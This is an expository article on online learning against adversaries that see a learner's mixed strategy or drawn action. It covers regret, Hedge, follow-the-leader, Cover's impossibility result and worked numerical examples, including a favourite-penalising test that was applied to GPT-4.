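# Adversaries that choose losses after seeing a learner's mixed strategy

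## The repeated choice game and what the adversary may see

Online learning is the part of machine learning that studies agents that must act repeatedly, each time before they know the loss from their action. In the simplest version, a learner has the same list of actions in every round, assigns a probability to each, and then learns their losses. The losses need not follow any pattern, and an opponent, called the adversary, may choose them to make the learner do badly. The main algorithms for the problem have roots in the 1950s, and *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (Peng and Zhang, 2022) lists uses that range from linear programming to computing equilibria in games.

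The adversary may fix all the losses before play starts, or it may see the learner's probabilities each round and penalise the actions the learner favours. Even against the second kind of adversary, the excess loss of Hedge, the best-known algorithm, over the best single action grows more slowly than the number of rounds. GPT-4 did worse when Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked it for its probabilities and penalised whichever action it favoured. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, they could not reject the hypothesis that its excess loss grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

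### The protocol

The game has T rounds and N actions. When the adversary sees the learner's probabilities, round t runs like this:

1. The learner commits to a mixed strategy p_t, a list of N probabilities that add up to one.
2. The adversary sets a loss vector ℓ_t, which holds one loss for each action.
3. The learner draws an action a_t from p_t and suffers the loss of that action. Its expected loss is the inner product ⟨p_t, ℓ_t⟩ = Σ_i p_t(i) ℓ_t(i).
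4. The learner receives feedback and moves on to round t + 1.

*Learning in Games (and Games in Learning)* (Roth) and *Minimizing External Regret* (Kesselheim, 2020) both let the adversary pick the losses after the learner has committed. Others, including *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (Gofer and Gilboa, 2020), have both sides move at once.

Feedback comes in two main kinds. Under full-information feedback, the learner sees the whole loss vector ℓ_t, including the losses of actions it did not take. Under bandit feedback, it sees only ℓ_t(a_t), the loss of the action it took.

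Most of the theory uses expected losses rather than the losses of the actions the learner draws. The choice makes little difference in a long game. Peng and Zhang state a bound for Hedge in each case, and the one for drawn actions is larger by a term of order √T, which is small compared with T.

### Regret

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action on the same loss vectors:

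Regret = Σ_t ⟨p_t, ℓ_t⟩ − min_i Σ_t ℓ_t(i)

Here is a game of three rounds with two actions.

| Round | p_t | ℓ_t | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Total | | (2, 1) | 1.9 |

Always playing action 1 would have given a total loss of 2 over the three rounds, and always playing action 2 would have given 1. Action 2 is therefore the best single action, and the learner's regret is 1.9 − 1 = 0.9. In rounds 2 and 3 the loss fell on the action the learner was more likely to choose, which an adversary that sees p_t can arrange.

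Regret measures the learner against fixed actions only, which is a modest benchmark. A player who switched from action 2 to action 1 and back would have lost nothing. Dynamic regret, a stricter measure, uses the best action in each round, and the learner above has a dynamic regret of 1.9. Ordinary regret can even be negative, because a player who switches can do better than every fixed action. The switching player's regret would be −1.

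Three rounds prove little, because theorists care about how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If the learner kept losing 0.3 per round more than the best action, its regret would be linear, reaching 30 after 100 rounds and 3,000 after 10,000. If its regret were √T instead, it would be 10 and then 100, so the excess per round would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. Regret that grows more slowly than T is called sublinear, and an algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret is sublinear on every possible loss sequence. This is hard to establish by experiment because a learner may do well on hundreds of sequences and still fail on one that nobody tried.

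The scale of the losses does not affect any of this. Most papers keep losses between 0 and 1, while Park and colleagues allow losses up to 10. Roth shows that adding the same constant to every action's loss leaves regret unchanged, and that multiplying all losses by 10 multiplies regret by 10, so regret that grows linearly still does after rescaling.

Decisions are judged by regret mainly because it requires no statistical assumption about the losses. If the losses came from a fixed distribution, one could ask how quickly the learner finds the action with the lowest average loss. An adversary need not follow any distribution, so there may be no optimal action to find, and regret instead compares the learner with how a simple alternative would have done on the same losses. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) treats the whole field as regret minimization under worst-case assumptions. Park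 and colleagues chose regret for language models partly because it tests how a decision-maker holds up in arbitrary environments. Regret also leaves out losses that no learner could have avoided. If the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to every action in every round, the learner loses T in total but has zero regret.

Regret holds the loss vectors fixed, but when the adversary reacts to the learner, a learner that had played action 2 throughout might have faced different ones. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposed another measure, policy regret, to account for this.

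### Four ways to choose

Suppose the learner in the table enters a fourth round under full-information feedback. Let L_t(i) be the total loss of action i before round t, so L_4 = (2, 1).

Follow-the-leader (FTL) plays the action with the smallest total loss so far:

a_t = argmin_i L_t(i)

FTL picks action 2 with certainty. The rule is natural but can perform badly. Roth gives the loss vectors (½, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and so on. After the first round, action 2 has the lower total loss by ½, so FTL plays it and loses 1. Action 1 is then ahead by ½, so FTL switches and loses 1 again. Over T rounds FTL loses T − ½, while either fixed action loses about T/2, so FTL's regret grows linearly in T.

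Hedge gives every action some probability and shifts weight gradually towards the better ones:

p_t(i) = exp(−η L_t(i)) / Σ_j exp(−η L_t(j))

The learning rate is η > 0. With η = 1, the totals (2, 1) give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73; with η = 0.1, they give 0.475 and 0.525. Gofer and Gilboa write the same rule as an update that multiplies each action's weight by exp(−η ℓ_t(i)) after every round and divides by the sum of the weights. They allow unequal starting weights, while the formula above starts them equal. Many papers call the algorithm multiplicative weights update, and Roth's version multiplies by 1 − η ℓ_t(i) instead, which is nearly the same for small η. In the formula in the appendix of Park and colleagues, the exponent contains the loss times the action's own probability, and the results do not add up to one. With two actions and zero losses, for example, they add up to a half.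 This is presumably a misprint, since the rule from which Park and colleagues derive the formula yields the standard update.

That rule is follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL). It picks the mixed strategy that minimises past loss plus a penalty R, which is usually lowest when the probabilities are even:

p_t = argmin_p { ⟨p, L_t⟩ + R(p) }

With no penalty, this is FTL. If R(p) is (1/η) Σ_i p(i) log p(i), the negative entropy scaled by 1/η, the result is exactly Hedge. Other penalties give other algorithms, such as one that uses the sum of squared probabilities and turns the totals (2, 1) into probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75.

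Follow-the-perturbed-leader (FTPL) gets its stability from noise. It adds a random number Z_t(i) to each total and follows the apparent leader:

a_t = argmin_i { L_t(i) + Z_t(i) }

The learner's mixed strategy is then the probability that each action comes out lowest. If the learner draws each Z_t(i) uniformly from [0, 2], it picks action 1 with probability 1/8. *Lecture Notes* (2019), a course text on optimization, credits Kalai and Vempala with the name follow-the-leader, but Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, trace the perturbed version back to earlier work by Hannan in 1957.

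FTL can switch actions when the totals change only slightly, and the oscillating sequence works by triggering these switches. *Online Linear Optimization via Smoothing* (Abernethy, Lee and colleagues, 2014) treats FTRL's penalty and FTPL's noise as deterministic and random ways to smooth this rule. With Gumbel noise, FTPL coincides with Hedge.

All four rules need the total loss of every action. Under bandit feedback the learner sees only the loss of the action it took, so it has to estimate the totals. EXP3, the bandit counterpart of Hedge, divides the observed loss by the probability of choosing that action, estimates 0 for every other action, and uses these estimates in the Hedge formula. On average the estimates equal the true losses.

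### Four levels of information

In every setting below, the adversary knows the learner's algorithm. The settings differ in how much of the play the adversary sees before it sets a round's losses.

| Adversary | What it sees before it sets ℓ_t | Order of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Nothing of the play | All of ℓ_1 to ℓ_T, then the learner's T rounds |
| Adaptive | The past actions a_1 to a_(t−1) | p_t and ℓ_t at the same time, then a_t |
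| Strong adaptive | The past actions and p_t | p_t, then ℓ_t, then a_t |
| Action-seeing | The past actions, p_t and a_t | p_t, then a_t, then ℓ_t |

A learner facing a strong adaptive adversary may also draw its action a_t early, as long as the adversary does not know a_t when it chooses the losses.

Suppose a learner commits to the mixed strategy (0.6, 0.4), and an adversary assigns a loss of 1 to one action and 0 to the other. If the adversary sees only the probabilities, it assigns the loss of 1 to action 1, and the learner's expected loss is 0.6. If it sees the drawn action, it assigns the loss of 1 to that action, and the learner's loss is 1 whatever the probabilities were. Randomising therefore helps the learner only when the adversary can't see the drawn action. If the learner never randomises, p_t puts probability 1 on a single action, so seeing the mixed strategy is equivalent to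 seeing the action.

Authors use the word "adaptive" for more than one of these levels. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) lets an adaptive adversary use the learner's past random draws but not the current one. Peng and Rubinstein, in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023), also use the word for an adversary that has observed past choices, and they note that one that sees the current mixed strategy is stronger than the usual kind. Peng and Zhang define that stronger kind as "strong adaptive", but their abstract also calls it simply "an adaptive adversary". The "adaptive loss sequence" of Park and colleagues also reacts to the current probabilities. Roth and Kesselheim give the adversary the same view but call it just "the adversary". A theorem about "adaptive adversaries" may therefore be stronger or weaker than it looks, and the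 only safe way to tell is to check the order of moves.

### When seeing the probabilities adds nothing

In the table, the step from adaptive to strong adaptive looks like a large one. For many learners there is no step at all.

If the adversary knows Hedge's learning rate, it learns nothing new from being shown the probabilities p_t. Hedge computes p_t only from past losses, which the adversary chose, so the adversary can compute p_t itself.

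The adversary can even compute all its losses before play begins. Hedge starts from equal probabilities, so the adversary knows p_1 and can choose ℓ_1 against it. From ℓ_1 it computes p_2, chooses ℓ_2, and so on. The result is a fixed sequence that an oblivious adversary may use, and it does as much harm as an adversary that follows the same rule after seeing each p_t. Roth's sequence against FTL works this way, and so does the adversary in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026), in a related game where a forecaster gives probabilities for yes-or-no events. That adversary simulates the interaction from the forecaster's description, using expected predictions in place of random ones, and then reveals the outcomes it has computed.

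The argument also strengthens the learner's guarantees. If p_t depends only on past losses, the learner's expected regret depends only on the loss sequence, so a bound that holds for every fixed sequence also holds for the one a reacting adversary produces. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) uses this reasoning to extend regret bounds for FTPL from oblivious to reacting adversaries, and *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019) makes the same point about any deterministic learner.

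With a bandit learner, the adversary must also see the past actions to compute p_t. EXP3's probabilities, for example, depend on which actions it drew, so an oblivious adversary cannot compute them in advance. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that sees these actions, mimics EXP3's computations round by round, and sets its losses accordingly. In general, seeing p_t gives the adversary no new information if p_t is a fixed function of a history it can see and it knows that function.

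Seeing p_t gives the adversary new information when p_t depends on something private, such as hidden memory. For instance, a learner may track only a random sample of the actions, and an adversary that does not know the sample can only guess p_t from the learner's past behaviour. Peng and Zhang's definition allows for this, since their learner computes p_t from a memory state and the strong adaptive adversary sees p_t.

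The learner's private information may also be a random draw that it makes before it commits. Suppose that FTPL draws its noise once, at the start, and reuses the same two numbers Z(1) and Z(2) in every round. It then plays action 1 exactly when L_t(1) − L_t(2) is smaller than Z(2) − Z(1). Each action that the adversary observes reveals whether the current gap in losses is above or below the hidden number Z(2) − Z(1). By raising and lowering the gap, the adversary can close in on that number and then predict nearly every move. Against an oblivious adversary the single draw is harmless, because expected losses are the same as with fresh noise. Hutter and Poland warn that against an adversary that sees past decisions, the algorithm must draw anew in every round to achieve good bounds. Fresh noise makes p_t a function of the past losses again, so the learner no longer has private information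 when it commits.

Learners with more complicated internal randomness can use a similar fix. *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* runs a separate copy of the learner for each round, each with its own random numbers, and follows copy t only in round t. The adversary has seen none of copy t's actions before then, so its choices up to that point cannot depend on copy t's random numbers.

Language models can also have private draws. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, the default prompt had the model reason step by step before stating its probabilities. A model normally samples such text piece by piece, so two runs on the same history may end in different values of p_t. (A sampling temperature of 0 removes most of this randomness, and the team used that setting for one set of fixed loss sequences.) An adversary that knows only the history can therefore estimate p_t but not compute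 it, so it gains from seeing p_t.

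## An adversary that knows the exact action forces regret on every learner

No learner, whatever its memory or computing power, can keep its regret sublinear against an action-seeing adversary, which knows the drawn action as well as the mixed strategy.

### The proof

In each round the adversary sees the learner's action a_t, then assigns a loss of 1 to that action and 0 to all the others.

1. The learner loses 1 in every round, which makes T in total.
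2. An action has a loss of 1 only in the rounds when the learner takes it. Its total loss therefore equals the number of times the learner took it.
3. Those N counts add up to T, so they cannot all be larger than T/N. At least one action has a total loss of T/N or less.
4. The learner's regret is therefore at least T − T/N = T(1 − 1/N).

With two actions, the regret is at least T/2, or 50 after 100 rounds. With ten actions, it is at least 0.9T, or 90 after 100 rounds. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (Belmega, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) uses the same counting argument but proves a lower bound of only T/2 for any number of actions, which is enough to show that regret is linear.

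If losses stay between 0 and 1, the adversary cannot guarantee regret of more than T(1 − 1/N). Suppose the learner ignores the losses and cycles through its actions in a fixed order, and N divides T. In the T/N rounds when it takes action i, it loses exactly what action i loses, so those rounds add nothing to its regret against action i. Each of the other T − T/N rounds adds at most 1. Cycling is thus the best a learner can do in this game.

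In this proof, the learner's loss is the loss of the action it drew. The expected loss ⟨p_t, ℓ_t⟩ would understate it. A learner that draws uniformly from ten actions loses 1 in every round, but ⟨p_t, ℓ_t⟩ is only 0.1. The inner product averages over the possible draws with the loss vector held fixed, while an adversary that sees the action changes the loss vector depending on the draw.

Calling this regret may seem odd, since every strategy loses T against this adversary. Even a learner that always played the best action would have lost T, because the adversary would have given that action a loss of 1 in every round. Policy regret, which accounts for the adversary's reaction, would therefore be zero.

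### Learners that do not randomise

If a learner never randomises, its mixed strategy reveals its action, so the bound of T(1 − 1/N) applies even when the adversary sees only p_t.

Hiding p_t does not help a deterministic learner, because the environment can simulate the learner, as *Online Learnability* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) points out. The bound therefore also holds against an oblivious adversary.

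A learner is deterministic here only if its action is a fixed function of the past. Hedge computes its probabilities by a fixed formula but then draws its action at random from them, so the bound does not apply to it.

Such a worst case can be very hard to find by testing. A deterministic program that predicts 25 yes-or-no outcomes, one at a time, gets every prediction wrong on exactly one of the 2^25 = 33,554,432 possible sequences. Anyone who knows the program can construct that sequence by simulating it and making each outcome the opposite of the program's prediction. Someone who tried sequences at random would almost never hit it, and would see the program get about half its predictions right.

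Belmega and colleagues describe the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which learns from bandit feedback. UCB picks the action with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for actions tried less often. When each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution, UCB's regret grows only like log T, which is the best possible rate. But UCB is deterministic, so an adversary that knows the algorithm can predict each action and force linear regret.

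*Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) gets around the result by either restricting the losses or letting the learner randomise. Suppose the losses are restricted so that one action, unknown to the learner, always has zero loss. A learner that always picks an action with no losses so far then rules out an action each time it suffers a loss of 1, so it loses at most N − 1 over the whole game, even if the adversary sees every action.

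For yes-or-no predictions, the learner can do better by following the majority of the predictors that have made no mistakes. Each time the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining predictors. With 1,000 predictors, one of them perfect, it makes at most 9 mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz calls the assumption of a perfect predictor "rather strong", and most of the theory instead lets the learner randomize its predictions.

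### A fixed sequence that defeats follow-the-leader

An adversary can force regret on follow-the-leader (FTL) while seeing very little. In one example, the losses in round 1 are (5, 0). From round 2 through round 25, action 2 has a loss of 10 in even rounds and action 1 has a loss of 10 in odd rounds. This is Roth's alternating example with all losses multiplied by 10.

| Round | Total losses before the round | FTL plays | Losses in the round | FTL's loss |
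|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | either action | (5, 0) | 5 or 0 |
| 2 | (5, 0) | action 2 | (0, 10) | 10 |
| 3 | (5, 10) | action 1 | (10, 0) | 10 |
| 4 | (15, 10) | action 2 | (0, 10) | 10 |
| 5 | (15, 20) | action 1 | (10, 0) | 10 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 25 | (115, 120) | action 1 | (10, 0) | 10 |
| Total | | | (125, 120) | 240 to 245 |

As in Roth's version, each later loss falls on the current leader, and the loss of 5 in round 1 prevents ties. FTL loses 10 in each of the last 24 rounds, for a total of 240, plus 5 if it chose action 1 in round 1. Always playing action 2 would have lost 120, so FTL's regret is between 120 and 125.

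An adversary that saw each action could have made FTL lose 10 in all 25 rounds, for a total of 250. FTL would have taken one of the actions at most 12 times, so the best action would have lost at most 120, and FTL's regret would have been at least 130. Seeing every action therefore adds only 5 to 10 to the regret that the adversary can force with a list of losses written before the game.

Fotakis's *PAC Learning and Online Learning* lists frequent switching and determinism as weaknesses of FTL. A rule that switched actions only when its current one trailed by 50 would never switch on this sequence, and its regret would be at most 5. But because the rule is deterministic, some other sequence would still give it high regret.

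People can be predictable in the same way. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon at Bell Labs built machines to play matching pennies, a game in which one player tries to guess which of two options the other will choose. *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2016) reports that, by some accounts, such a machine guessed untrained players' choices correctly more than half the time. The machine could not see a player's next choice, so it had to find patterns in the past ones.

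### What Cover proved

Shalev-Shwartz and Belmega et al. both call the failure of deterministic learners "Cover's impossibility result", after the information theorist Thomas Cover. Another paper by Shalev-Shwartz describes it as "discovered by Cover". Authors credit a mid-1960s paper, which they variously date to 1965, 1966 or 1967.

Rakhlin and Sridharan's account of that paper centres on a more encouraging theorem, about learners that randomise. Any forecaster that predicts n yes-or-no outcomes is wrong half the time on average over all 2^n sequences, so a low error rate on some sequences means a high one on others. Cover asked which error rates a forecaster can achieve when a rate is specified in advance for each sequence. Suppose that changing a single outcome never changes the specified rate by more than 1/n. Then some randomised forecaster achieves exactly the specified rates if and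 only if they average one half.

One specification that passes this test is the share of the rarer outcome plus a term of order 1/√n. That share is the error rate of the better fixed prediction, "always yes" or "always no", so the forecaster's regret is of order √n on every sequence. Rakhlin and Sridharan add that no deterministic method can do this, but they do not attribute that remark to Cover. The name "Cover's impossibility result" is therefore safe to use for the argument, but it is weak evidence that Cover was the first to make it.

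*Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (2010) traces the study of prediction without statistical assumptions to work by Robbins in 1950. Blackwell's 1955 RAND memorandum, later published in a journal as *The prediction of sequences* (Blackwell, 2003), studies how reliably one can predict against all possible sequences of zeros and ones. The forecaster must say when the pair (1, 0) is not coming next, and can get arbitrarily close to a reliability of 3/4 but cannot reach it.

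Cover's method for two actions also contrasts with FTL. When one action has a loss of 1 and the other 0 in each round, the general formula in *Operationalizing Stein's Method for Online Linear Optimization* (Zhang and Ramdas, 2026) reduces to a simple rule. The learner plays each action with the probability that it would finish with the lower total loss if the current round were skipped and fair coin flips decided all the later ones. The probability of a tie is split equally between the two actions.

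In round 2 of a 25-round game, for example, one action leads by 1. With the imaginary flips, it would finish ahead with probability 0.5 and tie with probability 0.16, so the rule plays it with probability 0.58, whereas FTL would play it with certainty. In the last round no imaginary flips remain, so the rule plays the leader with certainty.

Over 25 rounds this rule has an expected regret of about 2 on every such sequence, while a deterministic learner has a regret of at least 13 on its worst sequence. For long games, *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) gives the regret of Cover's method as √(T/2π) plus a constant, and no method can improve on the leading term. After 10,000 rounds that term is about 40, while an adversary that sees the action would force a regret of at least 5,000. Cover's method needs to know T in advance and allows only these all-or-nothing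 losses.

### What randomisation buys

Drawing the action at random protects the learner even when the adversary sees the probabilities, as two rounds of Cover's method show. In round 1 of the 25-round game, the actions are tied, so the learner splits its probability evenly and its expected loss is 0.5. In round 2, the adversary sees that the leader has probability 0.58 and puts the loss there. The learner's expected loss is 0.58, and the actions are tied again with a loss of 1 each. The learner's total expected loss is 1.08, which is 0.08 more than the loss of either action. A deterministic learner would have lost 2, which is 1 more than either action.

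Shalev-Shwartz allows the adversary to know the learner's strategy and the random numbers from earlier rounds, but not those from the current round. Belmega and colleagues also let the adversary know the mixed strategy, and note that the impossibility result would apply if it also knew the action drawn from that strategy.

To keep its regret low, a learner must hide its draws and also adjust its odds to the losses in the right way. A learner that flips a fair coin in every round has an expected regret of 2.5 on the alternating sequence, where FTL's regret is at least 120. But if action 1 had a loss of 10 in every round and action 2 always had 0, the coin-flipper would lose 125 in expectation over 25 rounds, all of it regret, while FTL would lose at most 10.

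Another strategy that fails, according to Sridharan, is to predict heads with a probability equal to the share of heads so far. Sridharan suggests testing it on a sequence in which the first third is tails and the rest heads. Over 3,000 rounds, always predicting heads gives 1,000 mistakes. The proportional rule gives about 1,099 because it shifts towards heads too slowly. This excess, about 99 here, grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Hedge shifts its probabilities fast enough to keep regret of order √T.

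Whether the draw stays hidden depends on the application. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies a language model that uses users' ratings to learn when to reply "I don't know". The system draws its confidence threshold for answering at random. In the paper's model, the adversary chooses each question and its correct answer using the system's past responses but not the current one. A user who decided what counted as correct only after reading the response would be an adversary that sees the action, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

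## The Hedge algorithm against an adversary that sees its probabilities

When losses lie between 0 and 1, Hedge with a suitable learning rate has an expected regret of at most √(T ln N / 2), even if the adversary sees p_t before it sets the losses of round t. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 59 with two actions and rises only to about 186 with 1,000 actions.

Hedge withstands a fixed sequence of losses, and Peng and Rubinstein find it "even more amazing" that it also withstands an adversary that reacts to it. One line of the short proof shows why seeing p_t does not help the adversary.

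### The proof

Hedge gives action i the weight w_t(i) = exp(−η L_t(i)) and plays it with probability w_t(i)/W_t, where W_t is the sum of all the weights. The proof bounds the final sum from above using the learner's losses, each of which shrinks the sum, and from below by the weight of the best action.

1. All totals start at zero, so every weight is 1 and W_1 = N.
2. Round t multiplies the weight of action i by exp(−η ℓ_t(i)). Therefore W_(t+1)/W_t = Σ_i p_t(i) exp(−η ℓ_t(i)).
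3. By Hoeffding's lemma, this ratio is at most exp(−η⟨p_t, ℓ_t⟩ + η²/8) for any probabilities p_t and any losses between 0 and 1.
4. Multiplying the ratios over all T rounds gives W_(T+1) ≤ N exp(−η × learner's loss + η²T/8).
5. W_(T+1) is at least the weight of the best action, which is exp(−η × best action's loss).
6. Combining steps 4 and 5, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

Regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

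Increasing η shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The two terms are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), which is the step size in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025). Their sum is then √(T ln N / 2).

The bound still holds when the adversary sees p_t because the inequality in step 3 holds for every loss vector with entries between 0 and 1, including the worst one for that p_t. No other step depends on how the losses were chosen.

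The six steps would also hold against an adversary that sees the learner's action, but they would bound the wrong quantity, because ⟨p_t, ℓ_t⟩ would understate the learner's loss.

Hoeffding's lemma follows from a bound on variance. As a function of η, the logarithm of the ratio in step 2 starts at 0 with slope −⟨p_t, ℓ_t⟩, and its curvature is the variance of the losses under a reweighted version of p_t. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the curvature adds at most η²/2 × 1/4 = η²/8. Gofer and Gilboa use the same argument but keep the actual spread of the losses in each round. With full information, their bound replaces T with the sum of the squared spreads, so a round in which all actions lose the same amount adds nothing.

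The lemma's bound is nearly tight when the learner splits its probability evenly. With two actions and T = 25, η is about 0.47. If one action loses 1 in the first round and the other loses 0, the sum of weights falls from 2 to 1.6244, a ratio of 0.8122, compared with the lemma's upper bound of 0.8124.

Other versions of the argument differ mostly in the constant. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) uses the same lemma where only some forecasters are active in each round. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) also tracks the sum of weights, but its bound involves the squares of the losses. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) allows losses from −1 to 1 and gives only the order of growth, √(T log N). Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review for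 economists, gives a bound of 2√(T ln N) over the whole game, which is 2.8 times as large as the one above. This difference matters in a short experiment. For 25 rounds, two actions and losses up to 10, the bound from Hoeffding's lemma is about 29 and Hartline's is about 83, so a regret of 60 would exceed the first bound but not the second.

### Coin flips do nearly as much harm

An adversary can force regret of the same order without seeing anything the learner does or knowing its algorithm. It can do this by flipping a fair coin for every action in every round and assigning a loss of 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

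Every learner has an expected loss of T/2 against these coins. The best action in hindsight does better by luck. Each action's total loss has a mean of T/2 and a standard deviation of √T/2. When N is large, the lowest of N such totals is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations, or √(T ln N / 2), below the mean. The expected regret is therefore about equal to Hedge's bound. Since this is an average over coin sequences, for any given learner there is at least one fixed sequence that causes at least that much regret.

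For 10,000 rounds the numbers are as follows.

| Actions | Regret that coin flips force on any learner | Hedge's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 59 |
| 10 | 77 | 107 |
| 1,000 | 162 | 186 |

*Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) credits Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues with showing that Hedge's bound is the best possible as both T and N go to infinity. With many actions, then, an adversary that sees p_t can do hardly more harm to Hedge than one that sets losses by coin flips without seeing p_t.

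The gap is wider with two actions. Using a single coin flip each round to decide which action gets the loss raises the forced regret from 28 to 40, which closes part of the gap. The rest is due to Hedge itself, since Cover's method keeps regret to about 40 on all sequences where exactly one of the two actions gets the loss each round.

### The favourite-penalising rule

The simplest way for an adversary to use p_t is to penalise whichever action the learner favours. With two actions, this rule assigns a loss of 10 to the more likely action and 0 to the other. Park and colleagues used this rule against GPT-4.

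The regret has an exact formula. Let the margin m_t be the amount by which the larger probability in round t exceeds one half, and let n_1 and n_2 be the numbers of rounds in which the adversary penalises actions 1 and 2, respectively.

The learner's expected loss in round t is 10 × (½ + m_t) = 5 + 10 m_t. Its total expected loss over the T rounds is 5T + 10 × (sum of margins).

The better action loses 10 × min(n_1, n_2). Since n_1 + n_2 = T, this equals 5T − 5|n_1 − n_2|.

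Subtracting gives

Regret = 10 × (sum of margins) + 5 × |n_1 − n_2|

Neither term can be negative, so the learner's regret is linear exactly when either its average margin or the imbalance |n_1 − n_2| divided by T does not shrink to zero. This can happen because the learner favours actions too strongly on average, or because it favours the same action too often, even if only slightly each time.

The table applies the formula to four learners over 25 rounds. When the two actions tie, a learner that must favour one favours action 1, and the adversary penalises action 1. The author calculated all the figures.

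| Learner | Sum of margins | n_1, n_2 | Learner's loss | Best action's loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-leader | 12.5 | 13, 12 | 250 | 120 | 130 |
| Puts 0.8 on the current leader | 7.5 | 13, 12 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Hedge, standard step size | 1.39 | 13, 12 | 139 | 120 | 19 |
| Always (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 25, 0 | 125 | 0 | 125 |

Follow-the-leader (FTL) puts probability 1 on the leader in every round, so every margin is 0.5. Putting 0.8 on the leader instead cuts the margins to 0.3. This lowers the regret, but the regret still grows in proportion to T.

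For losses up to 10, Hedge's standard step size is about 0.047, a tenth of the 0.47 used for losses up to 1. In round 1, Hedge splits its probability evenly and the adversary gives action 1 a loss of 10. In round 2, Hedge puts probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.47)) = 0.616 on action 2, and the adversary gives that action a loss of 10. The totals are then level, and the same two rounds repeat. Over 25 rounds, Hedge's larger probability exceeds one half by 0.116 in 12 rounds and equals one half in the other 13. The 12 pairs of rounds add 13.9 to Hedge's regret and the last round adds 5, for a total of 18.9, compared with a guarantee of at most 29.4.

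Over 10,000 rounds, FTL's regret would be 50,000, and the learner that puts 0.8 on the leader would have a regret of 30,000. Hedge's regret would be about 294 if it used a smaller step size suited to the longer game. If it kept the step size for 25 rounds, its larger probability would keep alternating between 0.5 and 0.616, and its regret would be about 5,800. With a fixed step size, that probability exceeds 0.5 by the same margin in every other round, so regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. Hedge is therefore a no-regret algorithm only when its step size shrinks as the game gets longer.

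These figures use expected losses. If Hedge sampled its actions, its total loss over 25 rounds would have a standard deviation of about 25, which is larger than the regret. A short experiment is therefore much more informative if it scores the stated probabilities instead of sampled actions.

### The learner that never moves

The learner in the last row of the table, which always answers (0.5, 0.5), has the lowest loss of the four, and no learner can lose less than 125 to this adversary. Yet its regret is almost as high as FTL's, because the adversary penalises action 1 in all 25 rounds and action 2 ends with a loss of zero. Under policy regret, it would do better than any fixed action.

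The figure of 125 also depends on how the adversary breaks ties. If it flipped a coin, n_1 and n_2 would differ by about 4 on average, and the expected regret would be 20. If it alternated, the regret would be 5.

A slight tilt in the probabilities has the same effect as alternating. With a step size of 0.001, Hedge never puts more than 0.503 on either action in this game, but it still slightly favors the action with the lower total penalty. The adversary penalizes the favored action, so the penalties alternate and the regret is about 5.3, much lower than with the standard step size.

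That evidence does not justify preferring the smaller step size. If action 1 lost 10 in every round, Hedge with a step size of 0.001 would barely change its probabilities and would have a regret of about 118. Low regret against the favourite-penalising rule therefore does not show that a learner has low regret in general. Interpreting high regret also requires checking which of the two terms produced it.

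### A worse adversary for Hedge

Hedge can face a worse adversary than the favourite-penalising rule. If a coin flip in each round decides which action receives the loss of 10, every learner has an expected regret of about 20 over 25 rounds, slightly more than the 19 under the rule. The rule maximises the learner's loss in the current round. But regret is also higher when some action's total loss stays low, and the rule spreads its penalties almost evenly.

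Gravin and colleagues found a better adversary. It first alternates between the two actions, as the favourite-penalising rule does against Hedge, and then penalises a single action in every remaining round. This final part lasts about T^(3/4) rounds, so its share of the game shrinks towards zero as T grows. For an even number N of actions, the adversary splits them into two equal groups during the alternating part. The regret it forces approaches √(T ln N / 2) as T grows, so nobody can improve the constant in Hedge's guarantee, even for two actions.

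Each part of the sequence corresponds to one term of the regret bound (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The alternating part adds about ηT/8 to the regret because Hedge overreacts. The final stretch adds about (ln N)/η with two actions, because Hedge is slow to shift probability away from an action that keeps losing. Hartline recommends the same pair of inputs, one alternating and one constant, for understanding how to set the learning rate. The favourite-penalising rule uses only the alternating part, so in a long game it forces about half the regret that Hedge's guarantee allows.

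In the 25-round game, the best split is 18 alternating rounds followed by 7 rounds with the loss on action 1. Hedge's regret is then about 27, close to the guarantee of 29. In most of those last 7 rounds, the adversary penalises the action to which Hedge gives the lower probability, which the favourite-penalising rule never does.

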